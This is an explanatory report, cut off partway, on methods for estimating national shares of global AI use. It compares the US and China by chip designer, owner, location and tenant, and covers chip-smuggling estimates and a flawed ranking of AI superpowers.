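# Measuring national shares of global AI use across chips, clouds and models

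## Deciding what a national share of AI use should count

A national share of AI use is the proportion of the world's AI use that depends on one country's chips, data centres or models. The United States and China both promote their AI products abroad, and officials and analysts often declare one of them ahead. Nobody measures worldwide AI use directly. Requests go to data centres in dozens of countries, most operators keep their traffic secret, and a model that anyone can download may run on machines its developer knows nothing about. Every published share is therefore an estimate from partial evidence, such as chip sales, cloud revenue, website visits or surveys, and depends on decisions about what to count.

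Trump administration officials have used America's global share to define success in AI. MeriTalk reported that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, told a conference in June 2025 that the US would have won if American technology made up "say, 80 percent of global compute" in five years. That September, Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, said of the race with China that "the metric is market share". According to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China*, Krishnan meant the market for chips, models and applications together, and suggested tracking it by counting tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Axios called the idea aspirational and thought it would be much harder to carry out than to propose, especially for Chinese technology.

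The two advisers want the same outcome, but one named compute, which is installed machinery, and the other named tokens, which are output. By July 2025 Sacks had moved to a third measure, "market share", with American companies holding 80 percent if the US wins and Huawei, the Chinese maker of chips and telecoms equipment, holding 80 percent if it loses, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation* (2025). The June speech also contained two targets, because Sacks wanted "a large compute differential" between the US and China as well. An American chip sold to the United Arab Emirates raises American technology's share of global compute but adds no computing power inside the United States.

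### The layers of AI use

Analysts divide the resources AI use depends on into layers. The bottom layer is accelerators, or AI chips, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. They differ so much in computing power that simply counting them is misleading, so analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak 8-bit operations per second.

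The next layer up is cloud computing, in which companies put accelerators into data centres and rent out their use. A cloud region is a group of data centres in one area from which a cloud company sells computing. The industry calls the companies with the largest computing fleets hyperscalers. These are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and, in some counts, Oracle.

After developers train a model, they or others can run it to answer requests. This is called inference, and it is what most people mean by AI use. People reach models through websites and apps, while software reaches them through an API, an interface for automatic requests. Some API traffic passes through a routing platform such as OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many companies' models and can count those requests. A model is open-weight if anyone with suitable hardware can download its trained parameters and run it. Users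 who do so on hardware they own or rent are self-hosting, and the developer cannot see that use. Makers of other products can often see use through telemetry, the usage records that software sends back.

Applications, such as a coding assistant or a hospital's triage tool, form the top layer.

Others divide AI into different layers. In *Tokenpolitik*, an essay for the Washington think tank CSIS, Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan add energy below chips and treat token production as the coming measure of national power. The US Commerce Department combines chips and cloud services into one layer and adds layers for data pipelines and cybersecurity. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* objects that chips, clouds and models are too narrow a basis for strategy, since durable profits may end up elsewhere and China is building positions in lower layers. That may well be right for strategy,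 but chips, clouds, models and applications have a practical advantage for estimating use because each leaves some record of who supplied whom.

### The formula and the choices inside it

Any share, at any layer, has the same form:

share of a country = units assigned to that country ÷ all units counted

The arithmetic is trivial. All the difficulty is in the words "units", "assigned" and "all".

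AI use can be measured in chips, dollars, tokens, visits or people, and the choice of unit alone changes the result. Jensen and Atalan note that Chinese models cost less per token than American ones. Chinese models must therefore hold a larger share of tokens than of dollars. Prices for the same model also differ between providers. In Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, the most expensive provider of that Chinese model charges about five times as much per token as the cheapest.

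The gap between two countries' shares can change greatly depending on the unit counted. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) catalogued 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. US companies operate 18 percent of the projects and Chinese companies 8 percent, a ratio of roughly two to one. Weighted by investment, which the researchers use as a stand-in for computing capacity, the shares are 48 and 5 percent, or nearly ten to one, because the US-operated projects are more expensive on average.

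Some units measure a stock and others a flow. Installed chips are a stock, counted on a given day whether they are busy or idle, and the busy ones may be training models rather than serving users. Tokens per week, visits per month and revenue per quarter are flows. Sacks's 80 percent of compute is a share of a stock, while Krishnan's token count would give a share of a flow. The two shares can diverge for years, because chips bought in one year keep running whatever models become popular later.

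A country's share of AI use depends on what the denominator includes. In a hypothetical world with 100 units of AI use, American companies supply 55, Chinese companies 35 and everyone else 10. Users inside China account for 30 units, all supplied by Chinese companies. The American share of world use is 55 percent. Excluding use inside China, on the grounds that the market is closed to American suppliers, raises the share to 55 out of 70, or 79 percent. Counting only American and Chinese supply makes it 55 out of 90, or 61 percent. Each version has a legitimate use. Excluding use inside China is better for judging who is winning over third countries, and including it is better for judging who has more AI. But an analyst who chooses the denominator after seeing the results can pick whichever one supports the headline they want.

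Units that nobody can assign to a country pose a related problem. Richardson and colleagues found no operator for 53 percent of their projects, which hold 36 percent of the investment. The American share by value is 48 percent if the total includes these projects and 75 percent if it excludes them. The higher figure would be right only if the unknown operators resembled the known ones, which is doubtful because Amazon and Microsoft are easier to identify than a provincial telecoms company. The researchers also warn that their figures probably understate Chinese operators because public data is lacking.

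The rule for assigning AI use to a country causes the most confusion. A chip can take the nationality of its designer, of its owner or of the country where it stands. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), applied all three rules to the regions of nine large cloud companies and found that a country's standing depends on which rule a government chooses. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, they counted 132 cloud regions with accelerators, of which 27 are in the European Union, 26 in the United States and 22 in China. The European Union is therefore narrowly first by location, if every region counts equally regardless of size. Most of the same infrastructure is American by chip designer, because most of the chips are Nvidia's. A model or application can take the nationality of its developer, of the company that runs the service or of the user.

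The US government has written its own rules for a programme that promotes complete packages of American AI technology to foreign buyers. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) presumes that hardware is American enough if US content makes up at least 51 percent of its value. Only value from manufacturing in the United States counts as US content, so an Nvidia chip made in a Taiwanese factory is less American under this test than under a rule based on the designer's nationality. For models, US persons must own and control at least 51 percent of the entity that holds the intellectual property. Under an exception for open-weight models, a French model can qualify if a US company deploys, adapts, secures and supports it, but a Chinese model cannot, whoever runs it. In effect, the programme goes by the operator's nationality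 when the developer comes from a friendly country, and by the developer's nationality when the developer is Chinese. This is coherent as trade policy but unsuitable for measuring shares, because it treats identical arrangements differently.

### One request and five countries

Suppose a firm in Brazil sends a request to a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. A US inference company runs the model on Nvidia chips in a US-owned data centre in Malaysia.

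| Rule | What decides it | Country credited |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Nvidia | United States |
| Chip manufacture | The factory, most likely in Taiwan | Taiwan |
| Data centre owner | The US owner | United States |
| Location | The site of the data centre | Malaysia |
| Operator of the model | The US inference company | United States |
| Model developer | DeepSeek | China |
| User | The Brazilian firm | Brazil |

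Five countries could claim the same request, and the usual data sources would record it very unevenly. Chip statistics would not reflect it, because the chips were already there before it arrived. The Brazilian firm's payment would count toward the US inference company's revenue. If the request passed through a routing platform, the platform would add the request's tokens to DeepSeek's total. DeepSeek's own website and app would have no record of it. A download counter may show a single download, from the day the inference company fetched the model, even if millions of requests followed. A survey would record the Brazilian firm only as a business that uses AI.

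Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick (2026) argue in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American success in chips and clouds is undermining the American aim of leading in models. China cannot make enough advanced AI chips for its own companies, let alone for export. American companies design nearly all the AI chips now in data centres, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold more than half of the cloud market. So Chinese models used abroad usually run on American hardware. US-owned data centres rent capacity to inference companies such as Together AI, Baseten and Fireworks, which offer Chinese models to any paying customer. At least 16 providers headquartered outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model.

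The count of 16 providers is good evidence that the model is easy to obtain outside China, but it doesn't measure how much the model is used, because a provider with ten customers counts the same as Amazon. It is also harder to show that Chinese models spread because of American infrastructure than to show that they run on it. If American hosts dropped Chinese models, users could still download the weights and run them on chips they already own, most of which would also be Nvidia's. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* notes that buyers of American chips are free to run foreign models on them, and that Chinese developers trained 100 of the 103 models they produced in one year on US hardware. This dependence is hard to dispute, but its effect on the popularity of Chinese models is unknown.

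The same facts can support the opposite conclusion. A commentary in Fortune (2026), published three months before the magazine's article by Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick, argues that cheap Chinese models are a distraction and that the United States will stay dominant as long as it controls the underlying infrastructure. The two articles differ on which layer confers power, and measuring shares cannot settle that question.

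The two sides of a policy dispute often focus on different layers of AI. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argues that selling American chips to China is self-defeating because the chips help improve Chinese models. Krishnan replies that the sales take revenue from Huawei and so slow its progress. Amodei is concerned with the model layer and Krishnan with the chip layer, and both effects could be real at once. A single "American market share" that combined the two layers would hide this trade-off.

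Renting further complicates the Malaysian case. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts US hyperscalers' investment in AI infrastructure across Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand at more than $21 billion. It expects much of the region's computing capacity to serve Chinese customers, who have reserved it on contracts of five to seven years. This capacity uses American chips and often has American owners, but it is located in Southeast Asia and rented by Chinese companies. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to American chips they rent abroad. The request from Brazil involves a Chinese model but no Chinese tenant, and Feldgoise and colleagues expect that route to stay open.

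### Supplier share and adoption rate

People use two different statistics to describe a country's standing in AI. Supplier share is the fraction of the world's AI use that runs on that country's chips, clouds or models. Adoption rate is the fraction of the country's people or firms that use AI from any supplier. If everyone in a country used only foreign chatbots, its adoption rate would be 100 percent, but its supplier share for models could be zero.

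The best-known adoption rates come from Microsoft, which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during a quarter. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the rate at 17.8 percent worldwide, 70.1 percent in the first-ranked United Arab Emirates, and 31.3 percent in the United States, which ranks 21st. The Emirates' higher rate does not mean that it supplies more AI than the United States. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* says the United States leads the world in AI innovation despite its adoption rank.

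Headlines about adoption figures can mislead. In the second quarter of 2026, Microsoft's measure of AI use among working-age people rose to 33.0 percent in the US and 18.8 percent worldwide, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). Only the US rank was unchanged. But when the figures came out in September, the advertising trade publication MediaPost ran *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026), which a reader following the race with China could easily take for news of an American setback. Neither the rate nor the rank measures whose AI people were using.

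Adoption rates do not add up to 100 percent across countries, because each has its own population as the denominator. A country's share of the world's users is its adoption rate multiplied by its population, divided by the number of users worldwide. The United States has about 220 million people aged 15 to 64, so a rate of 33.0 percent means about 72 million users. The world has about 5.3 billion people of that age, and a rate of 18.8 percent means about a billion users. Americans are therefore roughly 7 percent of the world's AI users. This figure is a national share under the formula, with people as the unit and the user's country as the rule, but it does not show how many of the billion users rely on American chips or models.

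## Counting AI chips by owner and by location

Chips are the easiest layer of AI to count. A few companies design nearly all AI chips, most of them report revenue every quarter, and their biggest customers are few and easy to identify. But the designers rarely disclose how many chips they have sold, and nobody publishes a full list of who owns the chips or where they are. The research group Epoch AI estimates sales, ownership and location from public information, and many commonly cited national shares come from its databases.

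### From revenue to owners

The method starts with sales. *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, by three of the group's researchers (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), covers chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei. For Nvidia and AMD, the researchers take each company's reported revenue, work out how much came from AI chips, and divide that amount by an estimated average price.

Estimating how many AI chips AMD has sold, for example, takes a lot of guesswork. The company reports a single revenue figure for all its data centre products, though it disclosed that its Instinct AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024 and that sales of the main series passed $1 billion in the second quarter. The researchers assign about $1.8 billion of the year's total to the last quarter. Price estimates for the main model at the time range from $10,000 to $15,000. If AMD had sold only that model,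 it would have shipped between 120,000 and 180,000 chips that quarter, so uncertainty about the price alone makes the high estimate 50% higher than the low one.

Counting the other three designers' chips requires different methods. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, a chip company that handles their physical design and places the manufacturing orders. Broadcom reported $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue for its 2024 financial year, and its managers have said that custom accelerators, including TPUs, make up 65 to 70 percent of such revenue. The researchers estimate Google's share of this, then estimate a price per chip from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. They estimate Amazon's total from two campuses that serve Anthropic, which held about 1.3 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips around the start of 2026. That was probably about half of all Trainium2 chips in existence, so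 the estimated total is 2 to 3 million.

For Huawei, You and colleagues rely on outside estimates, which differ. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, projected about 805,000 Ascend chips for 2025. The US Commerce Department's figure was lower, at 200,000, possibly because it counted only chips made entirely within China. The researchers chose about 800,000, mainly because SemiAnalysis had published the most detailed work.

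The next step is to convert chip counts into H100e. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the peak 8-bit speed of an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 counts as about two thirds of an H100e.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* then divides the total among owners, using vendors' disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. Chips that a cloud company rents out count as the cloud company's. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the heaviest users of AI chips, hardly appear because they rent most of their computing from Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, Google and others. The Chinese category covers chips that Epoch AI infers went to companies based in China. It includes Huawei's Ascend chips and nearly all of the weaker models, such as Nvidia's H20, that American designers made to comply with US export controls.

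Prices, product mixes and customers' shares are uncertain, so Epoch AI uses a Monte Carlo model. The model draws a random value for each uncertain input from a plausible range, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. Epoch AI uses the median as its headline estimate and the 5th and 95th percentiles as the ends of a 90 percent interval. The accuracy of the interval depends on the ranges that the researchers chose.

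Two owners' intervals can also overlap even when one almost certainly owns more chips. Much of the uncertainty about Nvidia chips is about how many Nvidia sold in total, and a higher total would raise both owners' estimates. The interval for the ratio between two countries is therefore a better guide to which is ahead than a comparison of their separate intervals.

### Shares by designer and by owner

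According to *Stack battles* (2026), by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, the American designer Nvidia accounts for roughly half of the AI chips installed worldwide and as much as two thirds of their computing capacity. Other American companies designed most of the remaining chips.

Ownership is nearly as concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held an estimated 71 percent of the world's cumulative AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The American share must be higher, because other American companies, such as Elon Musk's xAI and the cloud company CoreWeave, also own many AI chips.

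Excluding smuggled chips, Chinese companies held just over 5 percent of the world's stock of AI compute. This figure comes from two comparisons in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The report equates 660,000 H100e with roughly 3 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, so the stock was about 22 million H100e. It also equates nearly 300,000 H100e with about a quarter of the compute that China had imported legally or made itself, so that compute was about 1.2 million H100e, or 5.5 percent of the world's stock. The five hyperscalers held 71 percent, so the American share by owner was between 71 and about 94 percent. Most of that gap is a category that Epoch AI labels "Other", whose owners it has not identified by country.

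China's share of AI chips is smaller by designer than by owner, because Chinese companies also buy American chips. You et al. estimate that Huawei produced 180,000 H100e in 2024 and 530,000 in 2025, for a total of 710,000, or about 3 percent of the world's stock. China's true share by designer must be somewhat higher, because the five tracked designers exclude Cambricon and other smaller Chinese companies.

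The Chinese figures depend heavily on the count of Huawei chips. If the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 chips for 2025 is correct, China's total of 1.2 million H100e would fall by about 400,000 and its share by owner would drop below 4 percent.

The date of the denominator matters just as much. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a world total of just over 15 million. Dividing China's 1.2 million by that older total would wrongly give 8 percent instead of 5.5. This mistake is easy to make because the stock grows so fast. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that it has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped TPUs totaling 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is more than all the AI compute China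 had legally imported or made by the end of 2025.

### Huawei's output

Huawei's annual production shows where China's share by designer is heading. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, while Nvidia will sell 5.9 million chips. Huawei's output is a quarter of Nvidia's by chip count but less than 4 percent in H100e (880,000 against 23 million), because the average Nvidia chip sold in 2026 has nearly seven times the rated speed. At the end of the estimate's range most favourable to Huawei, its H100e output is 6 percent of Nvidia's.

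An article published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, reached a similar result from a different starting point. The article, which argues against loosening export controls, deliberately assumed that Huawei would produce a very large number of chips in 2026, two million, and still put its computing power at 4 percent of Nvidia's. Because the results agree, a modest error in the number of chips is unlikely to change the conclusion.

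High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside the processor in most AI chips, is the main limit on Huawei's production. Huawei has been using up a stockpile of foreign memory, and half of its expected 2026 chips use a slower substitute. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei can use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

Four percent of Nvidia's output is less than 4 percent of the world's, because Google, Amazon and AMD also make chips. The 4 percent figure is also not China's share of new computing power, because Chinese companies obtain Nvidia chips too, both legally and illegally.

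### Locating chips through customs records

An AI chip may be in a different country from its owner. American hyperscalers run data centres on every inhabited continent, and a Chinese company may own servers in Singapore. Epoch AI estimates where chips end up by combining many countries' customs records with data on domestic production. Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, so nearly every other country has to import them, and each import should appear in customs records.

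Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. The American figure is almost the same as the five hyperscalers' 71 percent, but only by coincidence. A Microsoft data centre in Sweden counts only towards the hyperscalers' share, while an xAI data centre in Tennessee counts only towards the American share by location.

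Customs records are poorly suited to counting AI chips because governments designed the categories for collecting duties, and none contains AI chips alone. Tom's Hardware notes that Nvidia classifies accelerators and graphics cards under code 8473.30, which covers computer parts in general. Many accelerators also cross borders inside finished servers, and the codes for computer systems do not distinguish an AI server from a cheap laptop. Analysts therefore look for unusual prices. In the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) divided the value of servers shipped to China through Malaysia and Indonesia by the number of servers and got an average of $350,000 to $450,000. Ordinary servers cost far less, so many of these must have contained AI chips.

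Re-exports further complicate the count because countries record them by different rules. When a server made in Taiwan travels to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia, while China records an import of Taiwanese origin. Nanos and colleagues found that China reports 75 times as much server trade with Taiwan as Taiwan does, partly for this reason. An analyst could count the same server as both Malaysian and Chinese, or miss it altogether. The mismatch also shows that goods reached China through a third country, but it doesn't show whether anyone broke the law, because trade statistics for the same route never match exactly and most servers need no export licence.

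Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two countries' trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Someone evading US export controls would have good reason to hide a shipment's destination when it leaves Malaysia, but much less reason to hide anything when it arrives in China, where selling these chips is legal. The $3.2 billion gap is therefore consistent with smuggling, but does not prove it.

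This asymmetry also matters for interpreting the 10 percent figure. Epoch AI's summary specifies that the figure includes chips made in China, but not whether it includes smuggled ones. A method that uses Chinese import records probably captures some smuggled chips, those in servers that importers declared openly. It would miss any that crossed the border undeclared or under a misleading code. Adding a separate smuggling estimate to the 10 percent would therefore count some chips twice.

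### Estimating smuggled chips

The estimate by owner doesn't have this ambiguity because it excludes smuggled chips from China's total. Epoch AI estimates those separately in two ways, by counting chips that leave the legal supply chain and by counting chips received in China. The two counts should be roughly equal, since every smuggled chip has to go through both steps.

Epoch AI's count of departures, which it calls diversion, starts from indictments and investigative journalism. Known allegations add up to nearly 300,000 H100e by the end of 2025, and two cases account for most of that total. In one, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's inspection found only about 86,000 of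 them in Megaspeed's data centres. Epoch AI reduces these numbers because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then scales them up to account for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption is that investigators have found a quarter of all diverted chips, with a range of 10 to 80 percent. The median estimate is 530,000 H100e.

The count of arrivals, or resale, starts from China's grey market, where reporters have interviewed sellers and seen contracts. Epoch AI multiplies the estimated number of vendors in 2024 (38 to 150) by the number of chips each sells in a year (about 200 to 12,000). It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gives a median of 700,000 H100e and an even wider range than the count of departures.

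Combining the two estimates gives a median of 660,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This interval is narrower than either original interval because the model averages the two sets of random draws. The narrowing is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are independent, and they may not be. Some of the same cases appear in both sets of evidence, and reporters who missed a smuggling ring moving chips out of Malaysia could easily have missed its customers in Shenzhen.

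Earlier estimates are similar but not independent. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that estimate through 2025 and got 452,000 H100e. Epoch AI's resale model follows the think tank's approach and uses its ranges for vendors and sales.

The Malaysian trade gap offers a partial check. In the Supermicro case, $2.5 billion of servers contained about 141,000 H100e. At the same price per H100e, the missing $3.2 billion would come to about 180,000 H100e, or a little over a quarter of the median estimate, which is plausible for one route among several.

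Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis give a larger total, stating that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, the data centre in Abilene, Texas, that serves OpenAI was running 250,000 H100e on 0.3 gigawatts, or 1.2 kilowatts each. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts would support about 1.25 million H100e, and more if the SemiAnalysis figure covers only the power the chips themselves draw. This is within Epoch AI's range, but the SemiAnalysis figure includes most of another year. Nanos and colleagues also find at least $11 billion of suspicious server trade in 2026, so an estimate that stops at the end of 2025 is probably well out of date. However, some of the 2026 trade may have been legal, since the US had licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China.

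Smuggled chips change China's share by owner as follows:

| Smuggled chips through 2025 | Chinese total | Share of about 22 million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 million | 5.5 percent |
| 290,000 (low end) | 1.5 million | 6.8 percent |
| 660,000 (median) | 1.9 million | 8.5 percent |
| 1.6 million (high end) | 2.8 million | 12.7 percent |

Every row uses the same denominator. The 22 million already includes the smuggled chips, because Nvidia sold them and reported the revenue. Smuggling only changes who owns them, mostly moving them out of the "Other" category. Counting them again in the denominator would lower the median estimate from 8.5 to 8.2 percent and the high estimate from 12.7 to 11.9 percent.

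In the highest case, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute and more than double its share. That would matter greatly for judging export controls, but China would still own far less compute than the five American hyperscalers.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

The smuggling estimates leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, because such renting was generally legal. Counts by owner or by location also exclude these chips from China's total. Only a count by tenant would include them, and tenants are the hardest party for outsiders to identify.

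Fortune (2025) described a case that Malaysia's government was looking into. According to the Wall Street Journal, Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data so they could build AI models on Nvidia chips in local data centres and take the finished models home. Customs records for chips would show nothing unusual, because the servers had entered Malaysia and stayed there.

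The US Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on remote access is meant to close this route. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, it also adds licence requirements for five countries, most of them in Southeast Asia, where the risk of diversion is high. A few days after issuing the rule, the department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to its list of restricted companies.

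The effects were quick, if the press reports that Nanos and colleagues collected are right. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and data centre operators with Chinese tenants began trying to sell their chips. But Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. Those chips would be American by designer and location but Chinese by owner and user.

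Nobody has published a direct count of the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Rhodium Group comes closest, with scenarios that compare all the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. If the US government lets Chinese companies keep renting through American hyperscalers, the American total peaks at 7 times the Chinese total in 2027. If it strictly limits remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences, the American total is 12 times the Chinese total that year. Assuming the American total is about the same in both scenarios, strict enforcement would leave Chinese firms with roughly 40 percent less compute. These are projections, and part of the reduction comes from smuggled and licensed chips rather than rented compute. But they suggest that a count by owner or location could miss a substantial part of what Chinese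 companies use.

Rhodium Group also counts chips differently for the two sides of its ratio. The American figure includes all chips located in the United States, even those rented by foreigners, while the Chinese figure includes all chips that Chinese firms can access anywhere. This is a sensible way to compare what each side could do in a crisis, but the two figures should not be used together to calculate shares.

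The rule will also affect the measures unevenly. If a Malaysian operator replaces a Chinese tenant with a Japanese one, China's share by user falls but the shares by owner and location stay the same, so the change would not appear in ownership or customs data.

### Why capacity is not use

Chip counts measure the capacity to run AI, which differs from actual use partly because chips take time to start running after they are sold. Nvidia and Broadcom record revenue when they deliver hardware to their immediate customers, which are often companies that assemble servers. Epoch AI notes that the assembled machines then have to reach their final owner, and that installing them can take further weeks or months. The world's stock of chips is growing by a factor of 3.3 each year, so a three-month delay would mean that about a quarter of all the chips sold so far were not yet running.

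Some delays are political. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200 chips were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not yet allowed them into mainland China on a large scale. An H200 has the same peak 8-bit speed as an H100, so by that measure these chips equal half of all the compute that China had legally acquired or made by the end of 2025. A sales count could already assign them to China, although they were not in use.

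Companies also use installed AI chips for much besides training models and answering users' requests. Google and Meta use them to choose which advertisements and posts people see. Epoch AI thinks these recommender systems probably require a great deal of compute, though neither company discloses how much. Whether they count as AI use depends on the definition, but few people who argue over who is winning the AI race are thinking of recommender systems. A separate analysis by Epoch AI concludes that the leading AI developers probably do not use most of the world's AI compute. Other chips sit idle because demand varies over the day and operators keep some capacity in reserve.

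A country's share of chip capacity matches its share of inference if every country devotes the same fraction of its capacity to inference. Suppose, for illustration, that operators in the United States used 40 percent of their capacity for inference and those in China used 60 percent. The American lead by location, 72 to 10, would shrink from about 7 times to about 5 times. Nobody outside the companies knows the real percentages, so any conversion from chips to use needs an explicit assumption, preferably with a range.

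The H100e unit measures peak arithmetic speed, which real workloads never fully reach. Epoch AI judges that Huawei's chips fall further short of their peak than Nvidia's do, because Huawei's software is much less mature. In this respect, H100e overstates China's capacity relative to other countries'.

Counting chips by arithmetic speed can understate the value of those with fast memory. Generating an answer requires reading a model's parameters from memory repeatedly, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. Huawei's Ascend 950DT does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100 but has roughly comparable memory speed. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, has about 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed but faster memory. According to Epoch AI, Chinese customers paid almost $18 billion for H20s that amount to only about 220,000 H100e. That is over $80,000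 per H100e, more than four times the price in the Supermicro case. Buyers probably wouldn't have paid so much if they cared only about arithmetic speed.

So H100e may well understate what China's legally imported chips can do for inference. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and chip-to-chip communication. The choice of unit matters a good deal, since Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year by this index, while 8-bit compute grew only 2.6 times. National shares measured by the index would be a better guide to AI use than shares measured in H100e.

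### Cluster databases and a ranking that went wrong

Researchers can list individual installations instead of inferring the number of chips from revenue. Epoch AI's database of GPU clusters, which are large groups of connected AI chips, records each cluster's location, owner, chip type and capacity. The information comes from news articles, press releases, research papers and existing lists of supercomputers. For the largest sites, Epoch AI also uses satellite images of cooling equipment, which is hard to hide, along with building permits and hardware specifications to estimate how much computing power a site contains.

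Such a list shows where particular machines are, which neither sales nor ownership data can do. But Epoch AI estimated that the database contained only 10 to 20 percent of the world's cluster performance as of March 2025. It also leaves out recent clusters with less than the equivalent of 1,000 H100s. From this sample, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the United States at about 75 percent of performance and China at 15 percent.

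China's 15 percent is nearly three times its share of the stock by owner at the end of 2025. Part of the difference is due to timing, because American companies bought enormous numbers of chips during 2025. Uneven coverage could explain another part. A sample gives accurate shares only if it includes the same fraction of every country's compute. If researchers had found 20 percent of China's compute but 10 percent of everyone else's, China's share would look almost twice as large as it was. Epoch AI believes the distribution is broadly representative but acknowledges that coverage varies between companies and sectors.

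A 2025 ranking based on this database was badly wrong. *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, published by the Texas data centre company TRG Datacenters, added up the capacity of 746 clusters listed by Epoch AI in each country. The United States came first with 39.7 million H100e, the United Arab Emirates second with 23.1 million and Saudi Arabia third with 7.2 million. China was seventh with 400,000, behind France and India. *UAE and Saudi Arabia among world's top three AI superpowers, analysis finds* (Combs, 2025) reported the ranking in the Emirati newspaper The National. The data site Voronoi (2025) also presented the figures as existing capacity and gave the United States nearly half of global compute.

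The ranking gives the Emirates about 188,000 chips, so its total for the country's computing power must be wrong, because each chip would have to equal more than 120 H100s. The chips Nvidia is selling in 2026 average about four H100s each. Even at that rate, which is generous for 2025, 188,000 chips would provide only about 750,000 H100e.

The power figure is also too low for the number of chips listed. The ranking gives the Emirates 6.4 gigawatts, or less than 0.3 kilowatts per H100e, while the Abilene site needs 1.2 kilowatts per H100e. The ranking's figures for its ten countries add up to 79 million H100e, about five times the world total that Epoch AI published several months later.

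The most likely cause is that the ranking counted data centres that did not exist yet. According to Epoch AI's documentation, the database includes planned clusters and marks them "Planned" in a status column. Anyone who adds up all the rows without filtering that column counts planned clusters as existing ones. In May 2025, The National (2025) reported plans for a 5-gigawatt campus in the Emirates, with a 1-gigawatt first phase called Stargate UAE. It is hard to see how the country could reach 6.4 gigawatts without that campus. The low chip count also fits this explanation, because developers often announce a site's power years before they decide which chips to buy. A planned site may therefore add to the totals for power and capacity but have no entry in the chip column.

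The same mistake probably pushed China down the ranking. Chinese companies and local governments publish much less about future data centres than Gulf states do, so counting plans favours countries that announce them. Even as a count of existing machines, 400,000 H100e would be too low for China, because Huawei alone produced more than that in 2025.

Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch AI's cluster data more carefully. They charted existing and planned clusters separately, and left China out of the chart of planned expansion because they had too little information about its projects. They also treated the figures for China's existing clusters as lower bounds because of the data's limited coverage and the secrecy around China's computing infrastructure.

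## Using cloud revenue and data centre regions

Chip counts measure computing power, whether or not anyone is using it. Cloud revenue tracks use more closely because it records what customers paid. The largest cloud companies publish accounts every quarter, so market researchers can calculate shares within weeks. Analysts also count the data centre regions where each company offers AI chips, and compare how much AI model developers earn.

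### Cloud market shares

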